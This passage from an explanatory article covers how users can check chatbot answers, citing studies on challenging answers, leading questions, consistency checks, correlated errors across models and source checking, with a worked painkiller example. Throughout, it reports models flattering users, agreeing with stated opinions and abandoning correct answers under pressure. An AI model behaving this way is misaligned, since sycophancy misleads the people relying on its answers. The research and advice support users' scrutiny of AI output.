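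Qwen3-4B, one of the four models, answered 660 of 1,000 questions correctly. When challenged, it corrected 43.2% of its 340 wrong answers (147) and abandoned 13.6% of its 660 right ones (90), for a net gain of 57 correct answers, or 5.7 percentage points. Its break-even accuracy was 76% (0.432 ÷ 0.568), above the 66% it started with.

The gain depended on letting the model finish its reply. When Lee cut replies off after 96 tokens (words or parts of words), Qwen3-4B repaired only 12.3% of its wrong answers and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. Chatbot users normally get full replies, so the higher figures fit their situation better.

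Users can't judge a single answer from an average gain over 1,000 questions. When challenged, Qwen3-4B kept 570 right answers and at most 193 wrong ones, so an answer it keeps is right about 75% of the time (570 ÷ 763), or slightly more often if some of the 193 changed to a different wrong option. Before the challenge, 66% of its answers were right, so keeping an answer is only weak evidence that it is right. A changed answer is even less reliable, since it is right at most 62% of the time (147 ÷ 237).

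### Larger models and harder memories

Lee's largest model had 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and commercial chatbots are generally much larger. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four larger models "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Right at first | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy | Kept answers that were right |
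|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 (84.5%) | 2 | 7 | 95% | at least 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 (65.5%) | 9 | 10 | 68% | at least 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 (66.5%) | 72 | 6 | 14% | at least 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 (36.5%) | 6 | 12 | 53% | at least 37% |

For three of the models, an answer the model kept after being questioned was about as likely to be right as one that nobody had questioned. GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its right answers, so an answer it kept may even have been less likely to be right than an unquestioned one.

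The wording of the challenge also had opposite effects on different models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 right answers when told "You are wrong!", ten times as many as after the milder question, while GPT-5.2 abandoned 30 instead of 72. Newer versions may behave differently, and users can't easily find out how theirs behaves.

Challenging a model's answers worked poorly as a check on questions that depend on memory. In *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B first answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. After a challenge that offered no alternative, it abandoned 71 of those answers and corrected only 12 of the 81 wrong ones. Two other studies of specialised or small models found similar results. A chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers when told it was wrong and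 corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. The models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) switched from right to wrong in over 40% of cases and from wrong to right in 14% or fewer.

The results probably differ because a model can find a reasoning error by working through the problem again, but thinking longer cannot give it a date it never learned. Tran also asked for short answers, which Lee's results suggest would reduce the number of corrections.

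Users should also ignore the tone of the reply. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, tested 14 models in 2,310 scripted disagreements. About a third of the replies contained an apology, and 59% of those apologies came with the original claim unchanged. A user who reads "I apologise for the confusion" as a correction may accept the answer she had doubted.

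Asking a chatbot for a confidence figure is similar to asking "Are you sure?". Saadat and Nemzer had each model rate its confidence from 1 to 100, then added the figure for right answers, subtracted it for wrong ones and took the average. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 69.0, which they interpreted as good calibration, but with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones it would have scored the same by saying 100 every time. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 8 to 10 points more than they would have by always saying 100, so their figures contained some information about which answers were right. In Tran's trivia test, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5.

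### Taking the hint out of the question

A user can also ask a question without revealing the answer she hopes for. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) began with 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds. They rewrote each as a plain statement, a belief and a firm conviction, and gave all the versions to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

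Two models then graded the replies for signs of sycophancy such as flattery and excessive agreement. Replies to the other versions scored about 24 percentage points higher on the grading scale than replies to questions, which scored close to zero, and scores rose as the user sounded more certain. Having the model turn a statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The UK AI Security Institute's public summary, *Ask Don't Tell*, therefore advises people to ask whether something is true instead of saying they believe it.

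The advice is sensible, but the experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, and none of the 40 questions had a clear right answer. A plain question also gives the model no opinion to agree with, so part of the drop follows from what the graders were looking for. Neutral wording removes only one cause of wrong answers. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a medicine will probably give that dose even when the question is neutral.

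A question can be leading if the user states a preference before asking it. In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, from naming a cat to choosing between job offers. When the user said she had settled on a name and then asked whether it was the better choice, models said yes 24 points more often than when she only asked. The increase appeared in 105 of the 106 models.

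Even when the question stated no preference, models said yes 48% of the time if it named only one option and 31% if it named both. A user who wants a comparison should therefore name both options and not say which one she prefers.

### Asking again from the opposite side

A user who has revealed her opinion to a chatbot can start a new conversation and ask as if she held the opposite one. If the chatbot agrees both times, its agreement is not evidence for either opinion. Most of the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested would have failed this check on most of the political and social topics they debated.

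If a chatbot fails a consistency check on factual claims, it has made a mistake somewhere. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) pairs each claim with one that is true exactly when the first is false. One claim might be that 61 is smaller than 72, and the other that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and a user can see this without knowing which number is larger.

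Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because a model that accepts a false claim and rejects its true opposite is consistent but wrong both times. Gorbett and colleagues examined false claims that two models had both accepted. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they found that only 30% to 78% of these errors showed up as contradictions, so the check could not distinguish the rest from correct answers.

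This check needs care when the question is about a decision. When Parikh's questions took the form "Should I go with Luna?" (a name for a cat), models said yes 71% of the time on average, whichever of the two options the question named, so they must often have approved both. Both answers can be right, because either name may suit the cat, but a yes to such a question means only that the option is acceptable, not that it is better than the alternative.

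Asking the chatbot for the best case against its own answer may help by bringing up a fact that the user can look up. The quality of the argument is little evidence of whether the answer is right, since the models that Pradhan and colleagues tested could argue either side at nearly full strength.

### Many wordings and many models

A more thorough version, nicknamed "opinion fuzzing", is to ask the same question many times, varying the wording and the model, and compare the answers. Widely varying answers strongly suggest that any single one depends on chance or phrasing. Many people try a simpler form. For example, Reddit users in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describe comparing chatbots to catch flattery.

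Agreement among a chatbot's answers is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 50 answers to each question. On a test of graduate-level science, the answers were highly consistent in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases they were wrong. Tran took 81 wrong trivia answers that had persisted when the questions were repeated once, and asked the questions again in a new conversation. All the errors persisted. This was likely because the program always chose the most probable text, but Ding's results show that errors can also persist when the program chooses text partly at random.

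Asking several models is a limited check because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but a user without legal knowledge could not have told which one.

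Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for such shared errors. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, and r is the correlation between their errors, then

chance that both accept it = p² + r × p(1 − p)

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and 80% of true ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept a false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the researchers measured for models' written answers, both accept it 8% of the time. Once the first model has accepted a claim, the second accepts it 40% of the time if it is false and 85% of the time if it is true. The second model's agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 85 ÷ 40, or about 2. If the models' errors were independent, it would multiply those odds by 4.

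Checking an answer with a second model from another company seems to help only a little. In an analysis of models' internal activations, Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly with another method of reading the activations. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that two recent models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, agree on wrong statements more often than chance would predict.

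Disagreement between chatbots is more informative than agreement. If one chatbot gives a deadline of 30 days and another gives 60, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to check the deadline.

### Asking for blunt criticism

Telling a chatbot to be brutally honest changes how it sounds, but probably doesn't make its verdict more accurate, because a model that has to find faults can find them in good work too. If it harshly criticizes 95% of good business plans and 98% of bad ones, a user who receives harsh criticism learns almost nothing about whether her plan is good.

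Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested a similar measure, a system prompt telling models to put accuracy first. Eight recent models talked to a simulated user who kept pressing for a favourable answer. The prompt reduced sycophancy in all eight. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of conversations with a sycophantic reply fell from 64.4% to 7.4%. But in conversations where the user had confided a worry, the rate at which the same model failed to respond to it properly rose from 5.5% to 41.8%.

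Most or all of the coldness was unnecessary for honesty. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth cut Gemini's sycophancy rate to 24.9% without making it colder than usual. The researchers wrote that prompt to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

Such instructions protect an answer from pressure but give the model no new knowledge, which fits Naveed and Fain's results for their accuracy-first version. Vaguer instructions are less dependable, and according to *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026), a broad instruction not to be sycophantic can backfire.

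It is more useful to ask the chatbot for specific faults that the user can confirm, such as a sum that doesn't add up or a missing contract clause. The user can then check the sum or the contract and disregard the reply's tone.

### Opening the cited source

Checking a source can reveal an error that every model shares, if the user finds the passage meant to support the claim. Opening the source is not enough. In the Theta experiment, people who clicked the links still gave the wrong answer nearly two-thirds of the time when the chatbot was wrong.

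Tran gave models one sentence from a search along with a question they had repeatedly got wrong. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the answer, but at most 16% when it did not. Sentences without the answer also caused models to miss up to 70% of questions they had previously answered correctly. Tran tested only models, but a page that looks relevant without stating the claim could mislead people too.

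A user can ask another chatbot whether the source supports the claim, but this check is least reliable on hard cases, where she most needs it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested 14 versions and settings of leading models on judging citations. They caught at least 93% of the easy cases they should have flagged, but only 52% to 83% of the hard ones. Their false-alarm rates ranged from 5% to 52%.

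Finding a claim on the page the chatbot cites doesn't prove the claim, because the page could be wrong, out of date or written to sell something. If the claim is missing, the user has learned only that the chatbot gave no support for it, and it may still be true.

### Leaving the chat

Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar page quite early to look up the claim and whoever is making it in unconnected sources, a practice called lateral reading. For a chatbot's answer, this means searching for the claim instead of following only the links the chatbot provided.

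The case for checking a chatbot's answer against an outside source is mostly indirect. An outside source is less likely to repeat the model's mistake, and nothing the user wrote in the chat can influence it. In the planted-error experiments, outside information such as source links helped people reject wrong answers. In the Oxford trial, people who used their ordinary sources were better than chatbot users at naming a relevant condition, but they still did so less than half the time, so searching may not help someone who doesn't know what to look for.

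A search can also fail to provide an independent check. The summary at the top of a results page is often another model's answer, and chatbots wrote some of the pages themselves. Five websites that copied one press release amount to one source. Users' hopes can also influence their search terms, and "is it safe" turns up different pages from "risks of".

When the subject is unfamiliar, the best independent source may be a person who can ask the user questions, such as a pharmacist or a housing adviser. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, 57% of chatbot replies to a user who challenged health advice referred the user to an outside expert or source, as did 49% for legal advice.

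### Facts, predictions and value judgements

Looking something up works for factual claims because the answer already exists. A contract either allows two months' notice or it doesn't.

No source can yet confirm a forecast, such as one that a town's house prices will fall next year. A user can check what the forecast is based on, including how often prices have fallen in similar conditions, and how wide a range the chatbot gives. She can also change a detail that should make no difference, as Betley and colleagues did when they swapped the name of the company a user wanted to invest in. If the forecast changes, something other than the evidence is affecting it.

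Averaging several forecasts removes some of the random error but none of the error they share. If the forecasts are equally good and any two have errors with correlation r, the average of n forecasts keeps this share of the original error variance:

share remaining = r + (1 − r) ÷ n

If forecasts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten forecasts leaves 55% of a single forecast's error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 50%. After the first few, adding a forecast based on different information helps more than adding another similar one.

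When a chatbot gives advice on a value judgement, such as whether to turn down a promotion to spend more time with one's children, the user can separate the factual reasons from the assumptions about what matters more. She can check the facts, such as how many evenings the new job would take up, but she has to decide whether she agrees with the assumptions. Searching can't settle the question, and agreement among five chatbots doesn't help much because they may have learned the same preferences.

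In experiments by Landes and colleagues, a bare recommendation moved people about as far as one with sensible arguments. A user is less likely to defer in this way if she lists the reasons without the recommendation and asks what she would have concluded from them.

### A question about painkillers

Suppose a man who takes ramipril and indapamide for high blood pressure hurts his back and asks a chatbot, "Ibuprofen is fine with my blood pressure tablets, right?" It replies that a few days of ibuprofen with food will do no harm. This is bad advice for him, because ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with these two medicines, can injure the kidneys.

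Suppose he normally expects such answers to be right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. He asks whether the chatbot is sure, and it repeats its answer. If this check works as well as it did with Qwen3-4B, which kept 86% of its right answers and at most 57% of its wrong ones, the odds rise to about 6 to 1, or an 86% chance that the answer is right. A second chatbot's agreement might then double the odds, but not if both models have made the same mistake.

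He would do better to spend the next minute rewording his question. He starts a new conversation, names both medicines and asks about the risks of adding ibuprofen. The new question removes the hint and includes a fact he had left out. People in the Oxford trial often left out facts too. If the new reply includes a warning about his kidneys, the two answers conflict and he knows what to look up. According to the leaflet in the ibuprofen box, people who take medicine for high blood pressure should speak to a doctor or pharmacist first. A pharmacist can also ask about his age, his kidneys and anything else he takes.

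Whether that conversation is worth the trouble depends on what a mistake would cost:

value of a check = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check catches it × expected harm if it doesn't

After the chatbot repeats its answer, there is still a 14% chance that the answer is wrong. Suppose the pharmacist would catch nine out of ten errors, and following bad advice carries a 1 in 50 risk of an injury the user would pay £20,000 to avoid, so the expected harm is £400. The check is then worth about £50 (0.14 × 0.9 × £400), which is enough to justify a ten-minute walk. If he had asked whether to put a warm or a cold pack on his back, and the wrong choice would cause discomfort he would pay £5 to avoid, the same check would be worth 63 pence, and he could reasonably just try one.

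The pharmacist can tell him only how long back injuries like his usually last, so any answer about how soon he will recover is a prediction. He has to decide for himself how much pain he will put up with to avoid a small risk, once he knows roughly how large the risk is.

Checking also takes time, which matters if the problem is urgent. If he also had numbness around his genitals or trouble passing urine, the nerves at the base of his spine might be under pressure. He should go straight to an emergency department, whatever the chatbot said, because a delay could leave him with permanent damage, while a needless visit would take up an evening.
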